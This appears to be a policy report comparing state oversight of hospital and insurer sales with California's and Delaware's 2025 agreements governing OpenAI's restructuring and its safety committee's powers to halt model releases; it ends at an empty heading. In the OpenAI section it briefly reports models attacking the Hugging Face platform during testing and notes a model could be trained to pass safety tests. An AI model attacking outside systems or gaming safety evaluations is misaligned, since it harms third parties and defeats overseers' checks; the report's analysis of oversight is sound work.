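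Insurance regulators can also review later sales between for-profit owners, whereas Massachusetts could not review Steward's sale of its hospitals' land. When Anthem bought WellPoint, the Missouri Department of Insurance (2004) held its own hearing on RightCHOICE's insurers and relied on undertakings from Anthem. Each review gives the state a chance to replace promises that have expired or worked badly.

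The license works best when the insurer has broken a specific rule. In February 2005 Blue Cross dropped a hospital in Pomona from plans covering up to 17,000 people, and Ehnes ordered it to restore coverage the same week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Awkward Start for the New WellPoint*. In 2008 the insurer paid $10 million and offered new policies to 1,770 people whose coverage it had canceled, according to California Healthline's *Anthem Blue Cross, Blue Shield of California Settle With State*.

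Fines do not always change a large company's behavior, however. The California Department of Managed Health Care took many enforcement actions against Anthem Blue Cross over its handling of members' complaints, including four large fines between 2009 and 2024 totaling $9.3 million, or about 1% of the 2007 dividend. The problems continued, and in January 2026 the department imposed another $15 million fine and an independent auditor for up to four years, according to the department's *DMHC fines Anthem Blue Cross $15 million for longstanding & widespread failures* (2026).

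A license is even less useful if the law gives the regulator no power over what members care about. In 2011 the department called an average rate increase of 16% for 120,000 Anthem customers "unreasonable" but admitted that it could not block the increase, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulator calls Anthem Blue Cross rate hike ‘unreasonable’* (2011). Even with weaker tools, it was easier to enforce AHMC's promise to keep at least 20 intensive care beds at Seton than to limit Anthem's rates.

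Garamendi found a partial solution for the smaller insurer, BC Life. The company had to raise the share of premiums spent on medical care and quality programs above the 2004 level. If the share did not rise, the company was presumed to be in breach unless it could show a good explanation. The state therefore did not have to prove why premiums had gone up, but the company could still blame a change in the kinds of policies it sold.

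An automatic refund would leave less to argue about. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion in premiums and promises to spend 85% on care. If it spends 82%, it owes its members $30 million, whatever the reason. Federal law has imposed a similar rule on insurers since 2011, so a condition today would have to set a higher percentage to add anything. The condition should also set a deadline for the audit. The California Department of Insurance's *Anthem Blue Cross Life and Health Insurance Company MLR Examination 2022* (2025) is dated two and a half years after the end of the year it examined.

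A dividend cap should limit the total paid since closing and last as long as the promise on premiums. The company could still pay its parent a reasonable share of each year's profit, but it would gain nothing by saving the rest until the cap expired.

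## State laws passed after hospital owners failed

Massachusetts could not review Steward's 2016 property deal because its law covered only sales by nonprofits. The legislature passed a much broader law in December 2024, and Governor Healey signed it on 8 January 2025. Rhode Island, which already had strong powers over hospital sales, has since adopted a rule on medical practices and proposed another on fines. In Pennsylvania, where Prospect closed the Crozer hospitals, the main bill had passed only one chamber by July 2026.

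### Deals between for-profit owners

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act enhancing the market review process* (2024) requires hospitals and other providers to give 60 days' notice of a "material change". The notice goes to the attorney general, to the Health Policy Commission, which tracks health costs, and to the Center for Health Information and Analysis, the data agency from which Steward withheld its accounts. Material changes include sale-leasebacks, conversions from nonprofit to for-profit, and changes of ownership or control that involve a private equity company or another investor with more than 10% of the equity.

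The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission's *958 CMR 7.00* (2026) applies to providers with at least $25 million in annual revenue and treats anyone with 10% of the votes as having control. The commission can demand an investor's audited accounts and information about its debts. It has 30 days to decide whether a deal is likely to affect health costs or competition significantly. If so, it can start a longer review, which normally ends within 185 days of the completed notice. The parties must then wait another 30 days.

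The commission cannot forbid a deal, but the attorney general can delay one by suing, because the parties then cannot close until a court gives final judgment. In other states, an attorney general usually has to persuade a judge to pause a sale. An attorney general with this power could bargain for conditions, as Minnesota's does, while the buyer faces a delay of perhaps years. But the office still needs legal grounds to sue, and it isn't obvious that burdening a hospital with rent violates consumer protection or antitrust law.

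The commission's review also uses the wrong test for an owner like Steward, because a hospital can become insolvent without raising its prices or gaining market share. The state's monitors had found Steward's prices low to moderate, so the commission might have had no ground for a full review in 2016, although it could have argued that higher rent would eventually raise costs. The commission must refer a provider to the attorney general if the provider has a dominant market share, high prices and high total medical spending, but other referrals are optional.

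The attorney general can also intervene in the commission's hearings and compel documents or sworn testimony about information that companies give the data agency, according to LexBlog. The act also makes investors liable if they know that a provider they own has made false claims for public money and don't report it within 60 days. This rule could apply directly to a firm like Cerberus, but it doesn't cover broken promises about services.

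### Selling the hospital's land

The act's simplest rule is in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 51G*. Since 8 April 2025, the health department has not been allowed to grant or renew an acute care hospital's license if the hospital leases its main campus from a health care real estate investment trust (REIT). Medical Properties Trust, the landlord of both Steward and Prospect, is one such REIT. The rule works without a monitor or lawsuit, because a REIT has little reason to buy a building if the hospital would lose its license as a result.

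However, the rule exempts any hospital that was already leasing its main campus from a REIT on 1 April 2024, and the exemption passes to every later operator. Eight Steward hospitals in Massachusetts had leases from Medical Properties Trust (Hall Render, *Weekly Health Care Real Estate Briefing*, 2024). The legislature presumably exempted them because refusing their licenses would have closed the hospitals it was trying to save. The state has had to deal with existing landlords in other ways, such as taking the St. Elizabeth's property. The Norwood Record reported the signing of a later bill about taking Norwood Hospital by eminent domain.

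The ban also covers only the campus with most of the inpatient beds, so an owner can still sell its clinics and medical office buildings to a REIT. Other kinds of landlord can still buy the main campus, as InvestmentNews' *Massachusetts moves to limit REITs' hospital ownership* (2024) pointed out while the bill was pending. The owner would have to notify the state first.

A REIT can also lend money instead of buying the building, as Medical Properties Trust did for four of the nine Steward hospitals in its 2016 deal. The ban would have stopped the other five leases but not the loans, and Steward might have mortgaged all nine hospitals. Steward would then have kept the land, making the hospitals easier to transfer to a new owner, but the interest could have been as high as the rent.

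California is relying on review instead of a ban. Since January 2026, AB 1415 has extended the state's notice requirements to private equity groups, hedge funds and some management companies, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *California OHCA Proposes New Regulations to Implement AB 1415* (2026). Draft regulations from May 2026 would make sale-leasebacks subject to review and require copies of the agreements, according to a supportive comment from a health care advocacy group in HCAI's *Informal CMIR Draft Comment Compilation* (2026). If California adopts them, it will learn about a property sale even when the sale happens years after the conversion.

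### Accounts and the first five years

Massachusetts has also tried to stop owners from hiding their finances as Steward did. The Center for Health Information and Analysis' *957 CMR 9.00* (2026), in force since 16 January 2026, requires hospitals and their parent companies to file annual audited accounts, and the parent's accounts must include its operations in other states. Acute care hospitals and their parents must also file financial statements for each of the first three quarters. Each hospital must name all its owners and report its loans, guarantees, management fees and rent. It must report a significant change, such as a new owner, within 45 days after the end of the quarter.

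A second set of rules, the Center for Health Information and Analysis' *957 CMR 11.00* (2026), followed in August for larger provider organizations. The rules let the state demand quarterly reports from organizations with private equity investment and ask about their total debt at any time. The organizations normally have 21 days to answer.

The fine for late information is up to $25,000 a week, starting two weeks after a written warning. Steward's 2014 accounts were about eight months late when the state's monitoring ended, so it would have owed at most about $800,000 under this rule. A company with $1.8 billion in revenue could choose to pay that and keep its accounts secret. The state now has two better sanctions. Under the act, a hospital cannot get or renew its license while it is behind on its financial reports. Under the commission's rules, the review period for a proposed deal does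 not start until the parties have met their registration duties. The threat to delay a deal is more believable than the threat to withhold a license, because delay hurts the owner without closing the hospital.

The data agency cannot fine a hospital merely because an affiliate failed to report. This is fair to a hospital that cannot control its investors, but the agency may then have to pursue an investment fund in another state.

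The commission can also require information for five years after any material change and refer what it finds to other agencies. The earlier monitoring of Steward also lasted five years, and it ended ten months before Steward announced its property deal. Under the new act, that deal and Cerberus's exit in 2020 would each have started a new five-year period. An owner that makes no further deals leaves this review after five years, but it must keep filing accounts indefinitely. The public may not learn much from the review, because the commission keeps nonpublic information confidential and decides what to report.

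### Rhode Island's proposed rule on fines

Rhode Island's Hospital Conversions Act already covered changes of control between for-profit hospital owners, so the state's newer rules address other problems. A rule that took effect on 28 January 2026 requires notice to the attorney general of certain deals involving medical practices (Ropes & Gray, *Rhode Island Adopts Final Rule Requiring Notice of Medical Practice Group Transactions*, 2026). It is meant to give the attorney general time to use antitrust law.

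Holland & Knight (2025) described the fines in the proposed version as $200 a day, starting 59 days before the deal, plus $100,000 if the parties closed without giving notice. A buyer that ignored the rule would owe about $112,000 at closing. That amount might worry a small practice, but a private equity fund would be more concerned about the attorney general's power to ask a court to pause the deal.

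A broader bill, H 7172, went to the legislature in January 2026. It proposed up to five years of reporting after deals involving large investors, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Mondaq's *Rhode Island Enacts Transaction Notice Requirements for Medical Groups*.

On 1 December 2026, Rhode Island Attorney General Neronha proposed a regulation on enforcing the Hospital Conversions Act. His office's *Attorney General Neronha proposes regulations to advance fair practices and oversight* says the regulation is meant to end confusion, "perhaps disingenuous in nature", about the fines he can impose. It would also write down several of the office's existing enforcement practices. The regulation could avoid months of argument in a case like the one against Prospect, in which Neronha asked for the $2 million maximum for each violation, but it cannot raise a maximum set by statute. Neronha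 leaves office in January 2027, so his successor may have to decide whether to adopt the regulation.

Rhode Island's attorney general still has less power over nursing home sales, which the health department decides. In November 2026, Attorney General Neronha objected to Advinia Care's purchase of three homes because of the company's debt and its payments to related companies. He asked the department to refuse the sale or attach conditions. An advisory council recommended approval anyway (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha objects to for-profit consolidation of Rhode Island nursing facilities*). Because Neronha could only comment on the sale, he had much less leverage than he had over Prospect's owners in 2021.

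### Pennsylvania's unfinished bill

Pennsylvania's House passed a bill on hospital deals in 2024, but it died in the Senate. After hospitals lobbied against the proposal, Democrats narrowed it to private equity and left out nonprofit buyers (Spotlight PA, 2025). The House passed the new bill, HB 1460, 121 to 82 on 10 June 2025, a few weeks after the last Crozer hospital closed.

The Pennsylvania House's version would let the attorney general review deals and challenge them in court. It would also ban sale-leasebacks by private equity firms, according to *Pennsylvania House passes bill to tighten oversight of private equity hospital deals* (Becker's Hospital Review). Craig Williams, a Republican who supported the bill, called the final version "weaker" because amendments had made it harder for the attorney general to prove a case, according to *Pennsylvania lawmakers move to regulate private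 equity deals in health care* (WHYY).

A Senate committee amended and advanced the bill on 24 June 2026, more than a year after the House vote. Pennsylvania's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, and any bill that had not passed by then has to be reintroduced. A broader proposal, HB 2115, went to a House committee in January 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *Pennsylvania Bill Would Expand Attorney General Oversight of Health Care Transactions*.

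The ban in the House version would have stopped Prospect's 2019 sale of the Crozer buildings, because Leonard Green still controlled the company. It would have done little about the 2022 ward closures, since Leonard Green had left by then and closing a ward is not a sale or merger.

### Testing the Massachusetts act on Steward and Prospect

The table assumes that the act was in force at the time and that the states where Prospect owned hospitals had the same law.

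| Event | Would the act have applied? | What the state could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Steward's property deal, 2016 | Yes | Stop the five leases through licensing, and get notice of the rest |
| Prospect's $457 million dividend, 2018 | Probably not | See the new debt in the next accounts |
| Prospect's sale-leasebacks, 2019 | Yes | Refuse licenses to hospitals that leased their main campus from the landlord |
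| Cerberus's exit from Steward, 2020 | Yes | Demand financial information, delay the deal, sue if there was a legal ground |
| Steward's $111 million dividend, 2021 | Probably not | See the payment in the accounts |
| Closure of Carney Hospital, 2024 | Only the closure rules, which barely changed | Ask the commission to analyze the effects, and impose daily fines |

The act's biggest omission is dividends. It neither bans them nor clearly requires notice of them, even when the owner borrows the money to pay them. The commission's rules let it use guidance to require notice of other significant "transfers of assets", and a very large dividend arguably qualifies. A clearer solution would be a law against paying dividends when a hospital company has less than, say, 30 days of cash. Prospect's 2018 dividend left it with about one day of cash.

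The act also gives the state no money for when an owner fails. An earlier version would have made private equity firms deposit a bond with the health department when they gave notice of a deal, but the final act dropped this, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Massachusetts H.5159 Seeks to Reshape PE in Healthcare*. The bond would have been the closest thing to Rhode Island's escrow. Massachusetts will probably have earlier warning of the next failure, but without a bond it may again have to pay for the rescue itself.

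The fines for breaking the closure rules are also small. The health department can fine a hospital $1,000 to $10,000 a day for each violation it fails to correct by a set date. Quincy Medical Center lost more than $100,000 a day in its last year, so an owner in that position would save money by closing early and paying the fine.

Some critics wanted a stronger law. Mary Bugbee, of the watchdog Private Equity Stakeholder Project, complained of "an avoidance of actually going after the business practices themselves", according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025). The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.1526* proposed refusing licenses to new for-profit acute care hospitals. The ban would keep out another owner like Steward, but in 2010 it would have ruled out the only buyer willing to take on all of Caritas.

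### Fewer buyers, dearer money and thin staffing

Opponents argue that these laws will drive buyers away from failing hospitals. In the Pennsylvania House Republicans' *Rapp Opposes Bill that Could Further Limit Health Care Access*, Representative Rapp predicted that independent hospitals would sell to large health systems instead, because only those can afford a long review. The Hospital and Healthsystem Association of Pennsylvania warned in 2025 that the bill could discourage routine partnerships that keep care available. By June 2026 it was neutral on the bill but maintained that inadequate payment for care was the cause of closures, according to its *HAP Statement on House Bill 1460* (2026).

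The worry about delay is reasonable, since a full review in Massachusetts can take 215 days, including the final wait. A hospital losing $3 million a month, as Quincy did, would lose about $21 million in that time. The rules also cover purchases out of bankruptcy. But the commission can clear a rescue in 30 days, and should when the buyer is sound and the hospital is running out of cash.

The evidence on whether stricter rules deter buyers is mixed. Strategic Global Management withdrew from the Gardens purchase in California after the state refused to relax its conditions. But Prospect's owners accepted Rhode Island's demand for $80 million, and Carney and Nashoba Valley had no acceptable buyers even before the Massachusetts act passed. The Massachusetts hospitals that found new operators after Steward's bankruptcy all went to nonprofits, which a limit on private equity would not have deterred.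 Private equity buyers may still matter for a hospital that no nonprofit wants.

A ban on REIT landlords could also make it more expensive for hospitals to raise money, since fewer investors can bid for the buildings. Hospitals can still take out mortgages, and nonprofits can often issue tax-exempt bonds, but a for-profit owner with poor credit may have to pay more or be unable to raise the money. The ban is too new for anyone to have measured this cost. The cost would have to be large to outweigh the benefit of keeping the land with the hospital, since rent made Crozer and the Steward hospitals much harder to rescue.

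Staffing may be the most practical objection, because the new laws require many accounts that agency staff must read. Massachusetts charges the industry for part of this work. Hospitals, surgery centers and some other providers cover 30% to 40% of the budgets of the commission and the data agency, before certain deductions, and drug manufacturers and pharmacy benefit managers pay smaller shares. The legislature still sets the budgets. The agencies have also been slow to start. The commission's new rules took effect on 8 May 2026, according to Robinson+Cole's *Massachusetts HPC Expands Reporting Requirements and Oversight Authority*, sixteen months after the governor signed the act. By comparison, Steward closed Carney about five weeks after announcing the closure.

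## What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

None of the new hospital laws applies to an AI company, so when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware relied on their general powers over charities. A spokesman for Delaware's attorney general said that such intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025).

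OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the for-profit, but it dropped that plan under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In the recapitalization of 28 October 2025, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose its directors must weigh. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the PBC, then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors.

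### A signed agreement and a statement

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object in a memorandum of understanding (MOU) of 27 October 2025. The text, published by the California Attorney General (2025), has 28 numbered paragraphs. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. The two documents contain nearly the same commitments, as a comparison by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, makes clear. From California's paragraph 7 onwards, the matching Delaware paragraph has a number two lower. (The numbers below are California's.)

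Both sides signed California's MOU, while Delaware's document is a statement by its attorney general alone. The litigator Tyler Whitmer argued in 80,000 Hours' podcast *OpenAI* (recorded November 2025) that either attorney general could sue over a breach. California probably has the simpler contract claim. Delaware has clearer authority over the Foundation's directors, because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation and Jennings represents its beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes as "all of humanity".

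The Foundation is the only party to the MOU on OpenAI's side, but the PBC is the company that has to publish reports and share information with the safety committee. If the PBC fails to do so, California would have to sue the Foundation and ask a judge to order it to use its control over the PBC.

OpenAI's promises also appear under the heading "Representations", followed by the words "It is therefore agreed". OpenAI could argue that some paragraphs only described its structure on the day of closing. That argument is weak for the duty to publish a report every year, but stronger for paragraph 3, which keeps the Foundation's own mission unchanged "as of the Recapitalization" and contains no promise about later years.

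In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was complying with the law but did not address arguments about the scope of his authority or whether California or Delaware law applied. The MOU requires suits to be filed in the Superior Court in San Francisco. It does not specify the governing law, but it applies Delaware's standard to the directors' duties, so a San Francisco judge may have to interpret Delaware law. Even so, because OpenAI consented to that court's jurisdiction, it would have a harder time than HCA has had in North Carolina arguing that the state cannot enforce the agreement at all.

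### Breaches and evidence

| Promise | What would breach it | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security (8) | The PBC removes the rule from its charter, or directors weigh revenue in a safety decision | The charter; board papers, minutes, emails | The charter is public; the PBC has the rest |
| The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a contractual right of approval (9) | The PBC acts without approval, or changes the contract without telling the attorney general | The contract; records of approvals | The attorney general should have the contract; OpenAI has the records |
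| The SSC's chair can attend PBC meetings and see the board's information (10) | The PBC excludes the chair or holds back a paper | Invitations, minutes, distribution lists | The PBC and the chair |
| The SSC can halt releases (11) | The PBC releases a model the SSC has stopped, or the Foundation cuts the SSC's powers without notice | The SSC's orders; release dates | The Foundation; release dates are mostly public |
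| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board within a year (14) | No such director by 28 October 2026 | Board lists | Public |
| The PBC publishes a report at least annually (17) | No report, or one that is not fully public | The report | Public |
| Leaders meet the attorney general's staff regularly (18) | They refuse to meet or to provide timely information | Letters and agendas | The attorney general |
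| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of listed changes (19) | It consents to a change too early or omits material facts | The notice; the date of consent | The attorney general and the Foundation |

Anyone can check the board list, but most of the evidence about safety decisions is inside OpenAI. The MOU gives California Attorney General Bonta no general right to demand documents, unlike the conditions Rhode Island set for Prospect. He can still use subpoenas, though these may not produce much. In November 2026, he sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents under unfair competition and public nuisance law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information."

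### What "safety and security" covers

The directors of an ordinary PBC balance its public purpose against shareholders' interests. Paragraph 8 is much stricter on safety and security issues, where OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all. But it is narrower than the old for-profit's operating agreement, which put the mission above everything else in all decisions, according to a May 2025 letter from Not For Private Gain.

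The MOU does not define "safety and security issues". The term presumably covers a decision to cut the budget for testing models. It is less clear whether a military contract, a product for teenagers or lobbying against a safety law would count. The answer determines whether the directors may consider profit.

Paragraph 8 covers every action and decision of the SSC's members in that role. Whitmer argued that this may let the committee decide for itself what falls within its remit. If so, its members could bring a military contract under the strict rule by reviewing it. But if the SSC never hears about a decision, the PBC's board or executives will in practice decide whether the rule applies. An attorney general should ask OpenAI for a written list of the kinds of decisions it treats as safety and security issues. The list might be self-serving, but OpenAI would find it hard to shorten later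 without explaining why.

Even with a definition, a breach would be difficult to prove because the rule concerns what directors had in mind. Few directors will write that they approved a risky model to make money. The best evidence might be a revenue forecast in the papers for a safety decision, but that would not be conclusive because the same board legitimately looks at forecasts when it discusses the launch as a business matter. OpenAI could make compliance easier to show by recording its safety and business discussions separately.

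Read literally, paragraph 8 requires only that the PBC's charter contain the rule. A director who ignores the rule breaches the charter, but not necessarily the MOU. The attorney general could then argue that the Foundation's directors breached their own duty to the mission (paragraph 5) by not removing that director.

Shareholders might also sue. Delaware law requires that they together hold at least 2% of a private PBC, or about $10 billion of shares at the October 2025 valuation. If the PBC lists on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares would be enough. Whitmer knew of no reported case in which shareholders had tried to enforce a PBC's mission this way.

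### The committee's undisclosed contract

According to OpenAI (2024), the SSC began in May 2024 as a group of directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, that made recommendations to the full board. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning.

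Two documents define the powers of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and neither is public. The board's written consent of 15 September 2024 lists what the committee oversees. The contract between the PBC and the Foundation gives the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". The committee had existed in its independent form for only about 13 months before the Recapitalization, so there is little past practice to show what that right covers. The phrase could cause the same trouble as "generally consistent" did at Mission Hospital. Bonta and Jennings should get the SSC's records from before the deal while the people who wrote them are still there to explain them.

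The MOU requires OpenAI to promptly give Bonta the contract and any material amendments. Unlike the public, he can therefore check whether the contract lists the actions that need approval and whether silence from the committee counts as consent.

Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require "mitigation measures", up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A model can also do harm before release, as when OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. Paragraph 9 covers model development as well as deployment, so the SSC can probably stop a dangerous test too. OpenAI could argue that the MOU mentions only halting releases, so the contract should explicitly state the power to stop tests.

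The SSC does not breach paragraph 11 by never using its power. If it approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the attorney general would have to show that its members had breached their duties as directors. Delaware judges normally defer to directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith, even if the decision turned out badly. The attorney general would need records made at the time of the decision, which the MOU does not require the SSC to keep. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) urged the attorneys general to insist on such records for important decisions.

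The committee also needs information. The chair receives what the PBC's board receives, so if executives do not tell the board about a near miss, paragraph 10 gives the chair no right to hear about it. Paragraph 13 could fill this gap. It obliges the PBC to give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models without charge, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute about what is reasonable. CharterCARE's local directors in Rhode Island had nothing as strong when Prospect refused to give them documents. But the Foundation's board has to request this access, and most of its members also sit on the PBC's board.

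### The same people on both boards

At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI said this was to avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap speeds up decisions but makes the Foundation's approval rights much less useful. For example, the Foundation must approve the sale of a major PBC business, but nearly all of its directors will already have considered the sale as directors of the PBC. The MOU requires annual training on the directors' separate duties, given partly by the PBC's own compliance officer.

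The Foundation's financial interests may also conflict with caution. It will receive more shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this could bias the SSC towards releasing models quickly. Most PBC directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies.

Paragraph 14 reduces the overlap slightly. The OpenAI Foundation met its deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also joined the SSC. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors were then not on the PBC's board, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*. The MOU's phrase "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) is a small drafting problem, because it could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the PBC's. Delaware's summary mentions only a requirement for two directors outside the PBC's board,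 which the Foundation now has, and it would be silly to sue over the difference. But a limit on the number of shared directors would have reduced the overlap more reliably, since the Foundation could meet paragraph 14's condition without anyone leaving either board.

Other shareholders can also remove PBC directors, though this is a fairly minor threat to the Foundation's control. The MOU permits it by giving the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but not the sole power to remove them. The PBC's charter requires a two-thirds vote for removal and lets shareholders remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carried one vote, removing a director over the Foundation's opposition would have required about 90% of the other shareholders' votes at closing, and the Foundation could then have chosen the replacement.

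### Reports and meetings

The annual report must "demonstrate" progress toward the mission, but the MOU does not list what the report must include. Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity, so the mission alone gives a reader little to measure. OpenAI could describe medical discoveries and cheap access to its products without mentioning any decision by the SSC. Rhode Island, by contrast, could tell that Brown University Health was falling behind because their agreement set a hiring target. The attorneys general could ask OpenAI to report at least how many releases the SSC reviewed, delayed and stopped.

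Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC executives four times a year. The schedule doesn't include the SSC, although it holds the main safety powers. Whitmer described the schedule as a minimum, and Bonta can ask for more. Since OpenAI has to work with his office on the agenda, he could make Kolter's attendance a regular item. He could then confirm in writing what OpenAI told him, which would make a false answer useful evidence later.

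### Notice of a change of control, but no veto

The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in its own Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review these changes at the Foundation's expense. Although the MOU refers to the cost of "making the determination", it does not let him reject a change, so he would need a court order to stop a sale.

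Three weeks is very little time, given that Jennings's review of the original deal took more than a year. A notice that omits material facts does not start the 21-day period, so Bonta's office can gain time by identifying what is missing. It should also keep experts under contract in advance, as paragraph 20 allows, because finding and hiring them could use up most of that period.

Paragraph 7 gives the Foundation a veto over a sale of control or of material assets, which is broader than the limit on asset sales that Steward accepted in 2010. But the Foundation keeps this veto and its control of the PBC's board only while it holds the Class N shares, and paragraph 2 lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up.

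The list of changes that require notice does not expressly include giving up those shares, though doing so would probably count as a change of control. But the Foundation must give notice only before consenting to a change, and it could argue that disposing of its own shares is not consent. Afterwards the PBC could change its mission without the Foundation's consent, so the notice requirement would have no effect. The MOU should have barred the Foundation from transferring or surrendering the shares without the attorney general's written approval.

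### Compared with the hospital agreements

The MOU has no end date and can be terminated only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot wait for its promises to expire, as Steward did. But a future attorney general could agree to end or weaken the MOU without the public notice that California's rules require for amendments to hospital conditions.

The MOU also does not provide for a standing monitor. The experts in paragraph 20 review only the changes that require notice, so the Foundation does not have to pay them to examine a year of ordinary safety decisions. OpenAI has separately invited four outside organizations to assess its models and safeguards on site, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organizations may discover more than a state monitor would, since they specialize in AI. But OpenAI chose them, and the MOU does not require OpenAI to keep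 them or to give Bonta their findings.

The MOU sets no fixed payment for a breach. Any such payment should come from the PBC and go into a fund that neither board controls. The Foundation is the party to the agreement, but making it pay would take money from a charity. The MOU also lacks the clauses on specific performance and legal costs that California obtained at Beverly Hospital. A judge could still order OpenAI to do what it promised, but the state would have to argue for that remedy.

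An escrow would matter less for OpenAI than it did for Prospect, whose hospitals needed cash to stay open. The SSC can stop a model release without spending anything. But an escrow could pay for a monitor and the committee's staff, and a $50 million escrow would equal about 0.04% of the value of the Foundation's stake at closing.

Bankruptcy is a more remote danger, but the MOU has no provision for it. The PBC is a for-profit company, so the bankruptcy rules on charities would not cover it. It could try to reject its contract with the Foundation, including the SSC's right of approval, and sell its models to a buyer that had made none of OpenAI's promises.

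### The case for leaving room for judgment

The hospital comparison may make the MOU look weaker than it is. Bonta reserved all his other rights, and both attorneys general can still use charity law against the Foundation. Its directors also have a general duty to serve the mission, and that duty can cover conduct nobody foresaw in 2025. A similarly broad duty might have given Massachusetts a better claim against Steward than the state's list of conditions did.

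A safety committee also needs more discretion than a hospital monitor. A requirement to keep twenty intensive care beds is as useful in 2030 as it was in 2020. But a test of dangerous AI abilities can go out of date within months, and a company can train a model to pass it. If the MOU had fixed the tests in October 2025, the PBC might now argue that a model was safe to release because it had passed them. Paragraph 11 avoids this by letting the SSC stop the release of a model even if it meets every threshold.

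Critics doubt that the directors will use this freedom. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Whitmer was more hopeful. He thought the public had lost a lot compared with what OpenAI was founded to be, but that there was a reasonable argument that the deal improved on how OpenAI had been operating, partly because the attorneys general were now paying attention.

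The argument for discretion is convincing about what the committee decides. It does not explain why the committee should be free to leave no record. An additional clause could require one without fixing any test:

> Before the PBC releases a new model, or begins a test its staff have classified as high-risk, the SSC will record what it reviewed, what it decided and why. The Foundation will send the record to the Attorney General within ten days. If the PBC releases a model without a recorded decision, it will pay all revenue from that model to an independent safety fund until the SSC has decided. The PBC is a party to this clause.

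A judge might consider the payment a penalty and refuse to enforce it, but would still have a clear breach to rule on. OpenAI would probably object that the records contain trade secrets and details useful to hackers. The attorney general could address that objection by having a monitor read the most sensitive parts at OpenAI's offices.

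## The first year of OpenAI's commitments

In the thirteen months after it signed the MOU, OpenAI kept its promises about corporate structure, which outsiders can easily check. There is much less evidence about whether it kept its promises on safety decisions, and an incident in July 2026 raised serious doubts that it had. In November, California sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC over that incident and others like it.

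### The public record

Most of the published evidence on individual clauses comes from critics. In early September 2026, the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) graded 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It rated five "compliant" and eight "presumed compliant", meaning it saw no sign of a breach but had little or no way to check. It rated three "potentially noncompliant" and none as a definite breach. The other four were partial, uncertain or not yet due.

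| Commitment (MOU paragraph) | Public evidence | Not For Private Gain's grade |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation controls the PBC through Class N shares (2) | It still holds them | Compliant |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security (8) | The rule is in the charter; how directors apply it is unknown | Potentially noncompliant |
| The SSC has a contractual right of approval (9) | OpenAI has not published the contract | Presumed compliant |
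| The SSC can halt releases (11) | Its chair testified to two formal requests for delay | Compliant |
| The PBC gives the Foundation staff and resources (13) | No known staff for oversight | Potentially noncompliant |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board (14) | Paul Christiano, appointed 9 September 2026 | Not yet due |
| Most PBC directors are independent (15) | Only Sam Altman is an executive, but several directors have business ties to OpenAI | Potentially noncompliant |
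| The PBC reports publicly at least once a year (17) | No report by early September 2026 | Not yet due |
| Leaders meet the attorney general's staff (18) | Nothing public | Presumed compliant |

The coalition opposed the restructuring, and Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote its assessment, also represents the plaintiffs in a private suit against OpenAI and four other AI companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The coalition's favorable grades are therefore more persuasive than its doubtful ones.

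The critics also disagree about paragraph 3, which kept the Foundation's mission unchanged at the restructuring. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of dropping explicit references to safety from the mission as part of the deal. Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI compliant with the paragraph because it found no announced change since the restructuring. Both could be right if OpenAI changed the wording just before closing. Bonta can settle this by comparing the Foundation's governing documents from before and after 28 October 2025.

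### Two requests for delay

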